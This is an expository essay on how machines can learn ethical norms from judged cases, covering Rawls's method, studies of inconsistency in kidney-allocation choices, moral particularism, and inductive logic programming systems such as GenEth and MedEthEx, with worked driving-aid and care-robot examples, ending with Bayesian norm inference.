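Even a competent judge's verdict counts only under certain conditions. She must not stand to gain or suffer from it. She must have looked into the facts, given everyone a hearing, and feel certain of her answer. She must decide similar cases the same way at other times, and other competent judges must agree with her. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult. Finally, she must not reach her verdict by consciously applying an ethical theory. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare before answering would produce verdicts that fit utilitarianism but give it no independent support.

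Each remaining verdict looks much like a labelled case, since it lists the facts and the conflicting interests and puts one interest first, without giving reasons. Rawls then looks for an "explication", a simple set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts, case by case. To be justified, the principles must also be ones that competent judges can accept after open discussion, and they must help settle difficult cases. The judges must sometimes give up a verdict and keep the principle, as in what Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. Rawls observes, for example, that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed, and withdraw the blame when somebody points this out.

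Rawls's procedure inspired one of the first attempts to have a machine learn ethical principles (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). The idea was to generalize from intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and repeat (*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Philosophy Now).

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) accepts verdicts from either experts or the public. Experts know more, but they tend to disagree where values conflict. A German committee formed in 2016 to write guidelines for automated vehicles readily prohibited distinctions by age or gender. But its guidelines on saving the greater number first prohibit offsetting victims against one another, then allow that programming a car to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". Awad and colleagues suggest asking the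 public about such conflicts, but concede that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may vote for its own interests at a minority's expense.

Rawls's procedure and expert consensus share a weakness. Both draw principles mainly from cases on which good judges already agree, then use those principles to settle the cases on which the judges disagree. Surveys can cover the hard cases directly, but their labels for those cases are less reliable.

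### How often people repeat their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices, three easy and three controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of two studies, 52 participants answered at least half of the questions. They gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time in the easy cases, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time in the controversial ones. All but five of the 52 changed their answer to a repeated case at least once.

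These figures make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time will give two different answers about 24 percent of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one controversial case. They were also less consistent when the two patients had nearly equal scores under the weights that Boerstler and colleagues had estimated from all their choices.

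*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar inconsistency in a larger group of 404 participants who had each completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case, and were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Better training could not remove all of that gap, because a model cannot reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat.

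Some of the changes may be improvements. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that one cannot tell which from the choices alone.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 members of the American public talked through their kidney decisions. While explaining themselves, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they lacked confidence in some of their decisions. A dataset of only the final choices would not distinguish a reconsidered answer from a tired one.

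Rawls would have rejected every label in these studies because the patients were imaginary. Accepting only verdicts on real conflicts, reached after a full hearing, would give a designer better labels but very few cases to learn from.

### One wrong label in ten

Some learners accept only a rule that fits every case, so a single wrong label makes them discard the true norm. If each label has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all n labels are right is 0.9ⁿ, which is 66 percent for four labels, 35 percent for ten and 12 percent for twenty.

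The conjunction learner from the first section shows which rule a learner adopts instead. The only rule that fitted its four labels was that harm without consent is wrong. Each row below changes one of those labels and keeps the other three.

| Wrong label | What fits all four labels now | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The punch is "fine" | Four rules, all limited to unintended effects | Every deliberate injury is fine |
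| The careless driving is "fine" | Intended harm without consent is wrong | Every careless injury is fine |
| The surgeon's cut is "wrong" | Harm is wrong | Every operation is wrong |
| Watering the plants is "wrong" | Anything without consent is wrong | Brushing a stranger's sleeve is wrong |

In every row, the learner finds a rule that fits all the labels, so it has no sign of the error. With more labels, it is more likely to detect the error, but only because no rule fits them all, which leaves it without a rule.

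Asking three people about each case and taking the majority verdict would cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, if their mistakes were independent. The chance of getting all twenty labels right would rise from 12 to 57 percent. But the kidney studies suggest that mistakes cluster in the hard cases, where a majority vote helps less. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is still wrong in about one case in ten. Alternatively, the learner could tolerate some misfit, but it would then have to determine whether a case that doesn't fit is a mistake or a real exception.

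### Choosing the features

In the first study by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients differed in how much they had drunk before their diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study included neither feature, so participants' answers could not have taught a machine to give a patient lower priority for having committed crimes, even if they thought it should. In the interviews, some participants wanted to count serious violent crimes, while others called them medically irrelevant or worried that counting them would add to existing bias. A designer who leaves crime off the list decides this question for all of them, whereas including it at least allows that it might matter.

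Recording a feature also requires choosing how to represent it. Several participants considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. A model that adds a fixed number of points per child cannot represent that view. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. Participants also cared about the same number for different reasons. To some, a long wait meant urgency; to others, suffering already endured; and to others, a place in a queue. A learner given only the number cannot tell these reasons apart, although they would lead to different decisions about a patient who joined the list late but is about to die.

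In the framework of Awad and colleagues, designers also decide in advance whether each feature counts for or against an action. In the framework's example, a patient refuses medication from a robot carer, which can accept the refusal or tell a doctor. The designers score both options for avoiding harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy. The learner then learns how large a difference in these scores is enough to justify one option over the other. It cannot learn that respecting autonomy sometimes counts against an action, because each rule it considers sets only minimum scores, and a higher score can never make an option fail a minimum.

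Designers do not have to choose all the features at the start. GenEth, a later system by the Andersons, adds features when cases conflict, and COMETH extracts features from written descriptions. But somebody still has to notice when a description leaves something out.

### Particularism and a network trained on killing

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same feature can make one action morally better and another worse. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but a bully's enjoyment makes his bullying worse. Most people assume instead that a feature always counts the same way. Peter Levine's *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* illustrates this assumption with a story about adultery. A reader may not know how to judge the story overall, but she thinks she knows that the broken promise makes it worse and that any happiness makes it better. Dancy's position is called moral particularism.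 *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) summarizes it as the view that there are no general moral principles and that a moral person is not someone who has them.

If a feature counts for or against an act depending on other features on the list, a learner can still find the pattern, but it needs more cases. With ten yes/no features of fixed weight, it has to estimate ten numbers. If every pair of features can interact, it has to estimate 45 more. If every combination can matter in its own way, it needs a separate verdict for each of 1,024 kinds of case. A more radical claim is that some feature nobody has listed could always reverse the verdict. If so, no finite list of features can guarantee the right verdict, however many labels the learner gets.

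Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how, since they can learn to classify examples without being given a moral rule. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes Guarini's first network, from 2006, which trained on 22 short cases. Jack killing Jill was permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but not in one where he made a lot of money. The network then classified another 38 cases fairly well. But because the names were also features, it could end up judging men and women differently unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. It also could not give reasons for its verdicts.

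*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) examines the internal workings of a later version of the network. This version processed each case phrase by phrase, starting with who did what to whom, then motives and consequences, and built up a description of the case as 24 numbers. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He modelled some of the cases on an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson, who imagined a person waking up connected to a violinist who will die if she disconnects herself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy resulting from rape. In the training cases, Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same reason as impermissible.

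In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, in line with its training. Yet when Guarini compared the 24 numbers for this case with those for the other cases, allowing for how widely each group was spread, it was closer to the permissible group. He concluded that Jill's reasons still counted in her favour inside the network, although the killing outweighed them in the final classification.

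Philosophers call a standard that works this way contributory. As a total standard, "killing is wrong" would settle every case of killing, but as a contributory one it means only that killing counts against an action, and self-defence may count for more. Guarini's network supports Dancy's suggestion that a system can classify new cases without anyone giving it principles. But contributory principles describe what the network learned quite well, so it does not show that morality can do without them. Guarini defends a middle position, in which a feature's weight varies with context but whether it counts for or against an action does not.

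The network is weak evidence against Dancy as well. Its cases involved only two characters, two actions and fourteen motives and consequences, all chosen by Guarini. It also learned far better when he made it classify each case before the description was complete. This trains the network on how the verdict changes as each phrase is added, which comes close to teaching it whether each feature counts for or against an action. A network trained on cases in which the same feature sometimes counts for an action and sometimes against it might have a quite different internal structure.

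Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have a simpler reply to Dancy. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents it, if killing in self-defence is permissible, the correct principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence", not "killing is wrong". But a principle with unlimited room for exceptions can fit any set of verdicts, so it cannot be used to predict the next one. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini relies on "surveyable" standards, which have limited length and complexity. Such a limit would give a learner the inductive bias it needs. Cecchini (2020) adds that, in practice, people need principles to guide their conduct.

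The kidney interviews fit the middle position better than either extreme. Some participants said that dependents mattered only if they or the patient were young, and one gave more weight to the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. In these examples, context changed how much a feature counted but did not reverse its direction. Interviews with twenty people cannot refute particularism, but a learner with few cases is still better off assuming that each feature always counts in the same direction, apart from a few known exceptions. A few dozen labels are enough to roughly estimate ten weights, but not 1,024 separate verdicts.

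### A case that decides between two rules

Suppose a designer has narrowed the possibilities to two rules. The first gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. The second does the same, unless the other patient has waited at least six years longer. The two rules agree on most cases. If one patient would gain 20 years and the other 5, and both have waited three years, both rules give the kidney to the patient who would gain 20. Even a thousand labels on such cases would not help the designer choose between the rules.

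She needs a case on which the rules disagree. Suppose patient A has waited one year and would gain 20 years, while patient B has waited seven and would gain 10. The first rule favors A and the second favors B, so a single reliable verdict eliminates one of the rules. The patients should match in everything else. If B also had three children, a judge might choose B for their sake, and her answer would not show whether waiting mattered to her. Keswani and colleagues built the first comparison in each interview this way, using a short program that set two features the participant had called relevant against each other and kept the rest equal.

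Random sampling can easily miss the deciding case. If waiting times are equally likely to be one, three, five or seven years, as in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the patient with less to gain has waited six years longer than the other in only one comparison out of 16. In a random set of 20 comparisons between patients who would gain different numbers of years, there is a 28 percent chance that no such case appears.

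The cases that separate two plausible rules are often the ones on which judges waver. Suppose a judge's usual answer follows one rule, but she gives it only 86 percent of the time. Her first verdict favours that rule by about 6 to 1. If she gives the same verdict a week later, and has not simply remembered it, the odds rise to about 38 to 1. The designer would therefore learn more by repeating this case than by adding any number of easy ones.

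## Learning an explicit rule with inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming searches for a rule that fits cases somebody has already chosen, judged and described. The rule is written in formal logic, so people can read it, check it by hand and trace each part to the cases behind it. The systems described here learned each rule from six or fewer judged cases.

### The formal task

An ILP system receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It looks for a hypothesis H, which is a set of logical rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, give the standard definition, in which H has to meet two conditions:

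$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{+}, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{-}.$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows logically from what is on its left. A hypothesis is complete if it meets the condition on positive examples, and consistent if it meets the condition on negative examples.

In the example with harm, consent and intention, the positive examples are "the punch is wrong" and "the careless driving is wrong", and the negative examples are "the surgeon's cut is wrong" and "watering the plants is wrong". The background knowledge records who did harm, who consented and who intended the harm. The hypothesis "an action is wrong if it does harm and the person affected has not consented" is complete and consistent. "Everything is wrong" is complete but inconsistent, and an empty hypothesis is consistent but incomplete. A hypothesis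 that lists the punch and the careless driving by name meets both conditions but cannot be used to judge new cases, so an ILP system also needs an inductive bias.

Some of that bias is a language bias, a limit on the form of rules. Programmers usually set it with mode declarations, which provide templates for a rule's conclusion and conditions and cap how often the system may use each one. Restricting the learner to conjunctions was a language bias too. Rules in the background knowledge add to the bias. For example, given a rule that a signed form counts as consent until the patient withdraws it, the learner can use consent as a condition even when the case records mention only forms.

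### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson's (2014) program GenEth learns rules in a dialogue with an ethicist. Their main example is a driving aid that must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving her lane or about to hit something. The ethicist gives both options a whole-number score on each relevant duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's.

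In one case, a driver weaves in and out of her lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting her autonomy, while leaving her in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicist judges taking control to be better, so we subtract the scores for leaving her in control, which gives differences of 2 for lane and −2 for autonomy. The table gives the differences for all six cases.

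| Case | Better option | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves, with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
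| 4. The driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no evident reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Reversing the signs in a row gives a negative example, a pair in which the first option is not the better one, so the six judgments yield twelve examples.

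GenEth's rules consist of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum for one or more of the differences, and one option is preferable to another under the rule if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth starts with a rule under which every option is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimums until the rule no longer covers any negative example. If that leaves a positive example uncovered, it adds a clause. It raises the minimums only as far as it must, to find the most general rule that fits the examples.

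After Case 1, the rule is "autonomy at least −1", which covers the positive example, whose autonomy difference is 2, and excludes the negative one, whose difference is −2. This rule misclassifies both examples in Case 2. The negative example has an autonomy difference of 2, so GenEth adds the condition "lane at least −1" to exclude it. The positive example has an autonomy difference of −2, so GenEth covers it with a separate clause, "lane at least 1". Case 3 introduces two new duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm, but the rule already gives the right answer. In Case 4, the rule would leave the driver in control, so GenEth adds "harm at least −3" to the autonomy clause and creates a third clause, "collision at least 1".

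Each of these rules can be used to predict the next case. The rule from Case 1 gets Case 2 wrong, the rule from Cases 1 and 2 gets Case 3 right, and the rule from Cases 1 to 3 gets Case 4 wrong. The rule from Cases 1 to 4 gets both remaining cases wrong, since it would let the driver keep speeding in one and run the person over in the other. This is a harsh test because new cases are most useful when they introduce conflicts that earlier ones lacked, but it also shows that the first four cases had settled little.

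From all six cases, GenEth learned five clauses:

| Clause | Cases it covers |
|---|---|
| Lane at least 1 | 2 |
| Collision at least 1 | 4 |
| Harm at least 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Speed at least 1, and harm at least −1 | 5 |
| Lane, autonomy, speed and harm each at least −1 | 1 |

"Harm" here means preventing harm, so a higher number is better. The paper's text swaps the clauses for Cases 1 and 5, but the arithmetic gives the matches in the table. The harm clause also covers Case 4, so removing the collision clause would leave the rule complete and consistent, though it would change the verdict in some new cases.

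GenEth can also extend its list of duties. Suppose the ethicist had begun with ordinary speeding and scored only autonomy and the speed limit. Taking control is better, with differences of −2 for autonomy and 2 for the speed limit. In the hospital case, leaving the driver alone is better, with differences of 2 and −2. Reversing the hospital case produces a negative example with the same numbers as the positive example for ordinary speeding, so no rule can fit both. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a difference between the cases. She can add a duty, such as preventing harm, or use a wider range of scores for an existing one. The three-feature learner had no such remedy in the case of the friend who broke a promise about a bicycle. The remedy assumes that both verdicts are correct. If one is mistaken, the ethicist will be looking for a moral difference that does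 not exist.

### A conflict the six cases leave out

Suppose a child runs into the road. The driving aid can take control and swerve out of the lane to miss her. If it leaves the driver in control, the car will stay in its lane and hit her. With scores like those in Case 6, swerving scores 2 better on harm and 2 worse on both lane and autonomy. Swerving is then preferable to staying under the harm clause, but staying is also preferable to swerving under the lane clause. Anderson and Anderson treat two actions as equally preferable when each is preferable to the other under the rule, so the aid has no reason to prefer missing the child.

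In none of the six cases do the duties to stay in lane, avoid collisions and prevent harm conflict with one another. GenEth gave each duty its own clause with no minimum for the other two, because no negative example required one. A rule that put staying in lane before protecting people, or the reverse, would fit all six cases, so GenEth learned nothing about how to combine the two features.

Over the range of scores in the six cases, the five differences can take 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations of values. Such ties, where the rule approves both options, occur in 12,995 of them, or 71 percent. This percentage measures how much the six labels left undecided. It doesn't predict how often the aid would be unable to choose, because many of these combinations would never occur on a road.

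If the ethicist adds the case with the child as a seventh and judges swerving better, GenEth has to stop the lane clause from covering the reversed example. The smallest change that works is to also require "harm at least −1" in that clause. The aid then swerves, and the share of ties falls to 56 percent. The conflict between damaging a vehicle and injuring a person stays unresolved until someone labels a case of that kind too.

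The ties also cause trouble when there are more than two options. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine use its learned rule to sort all its possible actions from best to worst. Sorting requires a transitive ranking, in which an option at least as good as a second one is also at least as good as anything the second one matches. The driving rule does not guarantee this. Consider three options that differ only on lane and harm:

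| Option | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and injure the child badly | 1 | −2 |
| Swerve and miss her | −1 | 2 |
| Brake in lane and nearly stop in time | 1 | 1 |

The rule ranks carrying on above swerving because of the lane, and swerving above braking because of the harm, but it does not rank carrying on above braking. A sorting program that compared only neighbouring options would treat the order in the table as correct, even though the worst option is at the top. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the approach to eldercare, in a simulated robot and a real one. Such a robot needs a check for cycles like this one, because a rule can fit the training cases and still produce them.

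In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan objects to an earlier step because he doubts that drivers have a moral duty to stay in their lane. He has deliberately left his lane to check his car for mechanical problems, and sees nothing obviously unethical in doing so when nobody is around. If the ethicist had dropped the lane duty, the aid would have had no reason to stay in lane and hit the child. But the ethicist would then have needed another explanation for Case 2, the weaving driver, perhaps a small risk of harm.

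### Four cases of refused treatment

GenEth grew out of MedEthEx, the system that Anderson and colleagues built on Rawls's idea of generalizing from judged cases. MedEthEx deals with a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker's duties are to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

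| Patient | Better option | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Refuses a medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
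| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

With three levels of preventable harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, 18 kinds of case are possible. From four of these, MedEthEx learned that the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or give up a large benefit. The rule also gave the intended answer in the other 14. The intended answers came from the work of the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

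Twelve of those 14 answers follow without any search for a rule, assuming that doing better on a duty never makes an option worse. The antibiotic case has the most at stake of the nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous, so it determines the answers to the other eight. The virus case determines one more, and the chemotherapy and surgery cases determine another three. Only the remaining two answers test what MedEthEx added by guessing. In both cases, treatment would prevent harm but not improve the patient's life, and the refusal is less than fully autonomous. Good coverage here depended mainly on background knowledge about which way each duty counts.

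Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because a weighted sum of the duties cannot reproduce the verdicts. Their four cases are enough to prove this. Let h, b and a be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + b), and the chemotherapy case requires h + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. But the virus case requires a > b, and the surgery case requires 2b > a. Together these give 2a > a, so a must also be positive, which is impossible.

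The proof depends on the scores, though. If the ethicist scored the autonomy difference for a fully autonomous refusal as 9 instead of 3, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. A rule made of minimums uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the scale changes its thresholds but not its verdicts. This is an advantage when nobody can say how many units of benefit a religious conviction is worth.

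### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which measures how often ethicists and the machine give the same answers to the same dilemmas. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on reminding patients about medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, and 123 of them (88 percent) matched GenEth's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question.

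This figure overstates how well the rules generalize. The test reused 17 training cases as questions, and GenEth had to fit those cases, so agreement on them shows only whether other ethicists accept the original labels. The project's own ethicist was also one of the five, and agreed with GenEth on every question.

| Answers counted | Number | Matching GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| All five ethicists, all questions | 140 | 123 (88%) |
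| Four outside ethicists, all questions | 112 | 95 (85%) |
| All five ethicists, new questions only | 55 | 38 to 55 (69–100%) |
| Four outside ethicists, new questions only | 44 | 27 to 44 (61–100%) |

The reported totals give only a range for agreement on the new questions, because the 17 disagreements could all concern new questions or all concern old ones. Even the top of the range would be limited evidence, since there were only 11 new questions across four domains. Only two of these questions were about driving, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other about a hay bale, with no mention of a vehicle behind. Neither involved a conflict between staying in the lane and a person's safety, so the test could not have exposed that conflict.

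The answer to the speeding question depends on how the ethicist scores mild speeding. If taking control scores 2 higher on the speed limit and 2 lower on autonomy, it is the preferred option under the rule. If it scores only 1 higher on the speed limit, both options are acceptable. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would raise agreement. It probably would, but respondents would then need to do less to identify those features themselves, and a driving aid has to identify them on a real road.

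The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had handled without an error. A rule can match one ethicist's judgments perfectly and still divide other ethicists. Arvan adds that a rate of agreement counts every mistake equally, but a machine that matches human judgment 99 percent of the time is unacceptable if the remaining 1 percent includes horrifying decisions. He also finds the high score unsurprising because the questions avoid the kinds of cases ethicists argue about.

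### Rules with exceptions

Everyday norms often hold by default but have exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which "not" can mean "not shown to be true". A robot can then apply a norm on incomplete information and withdraw its conclusion when it learns more.

In their care-home example, a resident called Carla asks a robot, Hal, to fetch insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal consults a human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic too. From six labelled cases, three unethical and three not, Hal learns this rule for a person P at time T:

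$$\text{unethical}(\text{takeInsulinFrom}, P, T) \leftarrow \text{person}(P),\ \text{time}(T),\ \text{not notdiabetic}(P, T).$$

In words, taking a person's insulin is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic. Because of the double negative, Hal must refuse when he doesn't know whether the person is diabetic, whereas a rule against taking insulin from known diabetics would let him take it.

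The learning program, XHAIL, works in three steps. It first collects the verdicts to explain, here the three unethical cases. For each one, it builds the most specific rule that the mode declarations permit, listing every allowed condition that held in the case. It then replaces the particular people and times with variables and searches for a general rule that covers the unethical cases and none of the others. In this example, the only available condition was whether Hal knew that the person was not diabetic, so there were four possible policies: always forbid, never forbid, forbid when he knows it, or forbid when he doesn't. One unethical case and one acceptable case would have been enough to pick the right one. The teacher did the hard part, which was thinking to ask about diabetes.

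A second rule, learned during the COVID-19 pandemic, makes it unethical to help a resident go out while the resident is infected. Dyoub and colleagues describe Hal using this rule to refuse to take a resident called Sara to the gym, because she had tested positive two days earlier. But the learned rule requires a positive result at the time of the outing, so it covers Sara only if Hal's background knowledge also states that infections last for days. The background knowledge listed for the example does not include this, though it would be easy to add.

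Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, trained a customer-service chatbot with ILED, an ILP program that revises its rules as cases arrive. The mode declarations allowed rules to use three conditions: that an answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits the customer's emotions. The trainer first gave ILED an answer labelled unethical, which claimed without evidence that a product was a healthy way to lose weight. From this case, ILED learned the rule that every answer is unethical. When given an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrowed the rule to answers without evidence.

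The next unethical example, "without our product you become fat", exploited emotions and spread a false belief, and ILED could not yet determine which of the two made it wrong. The trainer then labelled as acceptable an answer that exploited emotions but spread no false belief. ILED needed only this well-chosen pair of cases to add a clause against answers that spread false beliefs. However, Dyoub and colleagues also wanted to teach the chatbot not to manipulate customers by provoking fear, rage or sadness, and the new rule allowed a frightening sales message as long as it was true and backed by evidence. To rule out such messages, the trainer would need a feature that separates manipulation from ordinary emotional appeal.

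### Whether ILP suits scarce data

Anderson and Anderson think ILP suits ethics, where agreed cases are scarce, better than statistical methods do, and Dyoub and colleagues make the same claim. These programs did produce sensible rules from a handful of cases, but in each example people had already reduced the situation to a few relevant features. In MedEthEx they had also decided which way each duty counts, and that assumption alone settled 12 of the 14 new cases. A statistical learner given the same features and assumption would also need few cases.

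Anderson and Anderson compare GenEth with one alternative, a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of questions. They report that the tree covered fewer new driving cases and was harder to read. Coverage is a poor measure of success here because GenEth's rule covers at least one option in every possible pair, and often covers both. A fair comparison would train both learners on the same coded cases and count correct verdicts on new ones.

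The number of examples needed also grows with the domain. MedEthEx had only 18 kinds of case, so four labels were enough to decide many of them. The driving example had only two more duties, but six labels left most combinations tied. Adding duties creates more possible conflicts, and an ethicist has to notice each conflict before she can label it. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes toy examples as characteristic of machine ethics and reports finding no set of test cases that appeared to be used outside the team that developed it.

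Noise is a more basic difficulty, because the formal definition requires a rule to fit even the wrong labels. GenEth also infers from the labels whether a feature is good or bad. In Case 1, the driver is safely avoiding an object, and the options differ only in the driver's autonomy. If the ethicist mistakenly judged it better to take control, GenEth would infer a duty to minimize autonomy.

Scores can also leave out important facts. Arvan imagines a driving aid that can prevent a pile-up, in which six people may die, only by steering into a neighbouring car and killing three children. On a scale from −2 to 2, both outcomes might score −2 for harm, and the lane clause could then determine which one the aid chooses. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that has an innocent manager imprisoned to raise its share price, to the benefit of ten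 thousand people. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons' approach would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. That follows for a system that adds up scores for duties, but a rule that sets minimum scores can protect autonomy whatever the benefit, as MedEthEx's rule does for fully autonomous refusals.

Their objection about disagreement is harder to answer. The labels rest on ethicists' intuitions, so the method has no labels to learn from where those intuitions conflict. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine sometimes cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. They propose deriving norms from reason, without labelled cases, by asking whether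 a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way.

An explicit rule does make these faults easier to find. Anyone who reads GenEth's five clauses can see that lane or harm alone is enough to decide a case, construct the case of the child in the road, and add the missing label before a car encounters that situation. A developer using a neural network trained on the same six cases would have to think of that conflict without clauses to suggest it, and then test for it.

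## Inferring norms with Bayesian models

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each candidate norm and updates it after every observation, so one misleading case makes the right norm less probable without ruling it out. An ILP program ends up with one rule, and in its standard form it can discard the right one because of a single wrong label. A Bayesian learner can also learn from behaviour without any verdicts, because if people behave differently under a norm than they would without it, their behaviour is evidence about whether the norm exists.

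### Fifteen returned trays

Suppose a newcomer to a canteen thinks there is a 0.05 probability that diners have to return their trays. She expects 90 percent of diners to return them if the norm exists and 60 percent if it does not, so a returned tray is 1.5 times as likely under the norm. Her odds for the norm start at 1 to 19, and each returned tray multiplies them by 1.5. After n returned trays, they are

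$$\frac{1}{19} \times 1.5^{\,n}.$$

A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so 1.5ⁿ has to reach 361. That takes 15 trays.

| Trays returned | Odds for the norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 15.4 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 23.0 | 0.96 |

When a diner leaves her tray behind, the odds that the norm exists fall to a quarter of what they were, because the newcomer expected 10 percent of diners to do this if the norm exists and 40 percent if it doesn't. Three or four returned trays offset one left behind. If the norm exists and one diner in ten ignores it, the newcomer will need to watch about 26 diners on average.

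How quickly the newcomer learns a norm depends heavily on what people would do without it. If 85 percent of diners would return their trays anyway, each returned tray multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 1.06, and the newcomer needs to see 104 of them. A machine therefore cannot do this update until someone gives it a model of what people want.

### Moral theories as weights on relationships

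Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed such a model for decisions that trade one person's welfare against another's. In it, a moral theory is a set of weights on six relationships: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (between particular people who help each other) and indirect reciprocity (among members of a wider cooperative community). Person i judges an outcome by

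$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j).$$

Here R is each person's welfare, the w terms are the weights, and f is 1 if i and j have the relationship in question and 0 if they don't. The share given to others, γ, is 1 minus the weight on self. The term φ covers any attachment to a particular person that the relationships don't explain.

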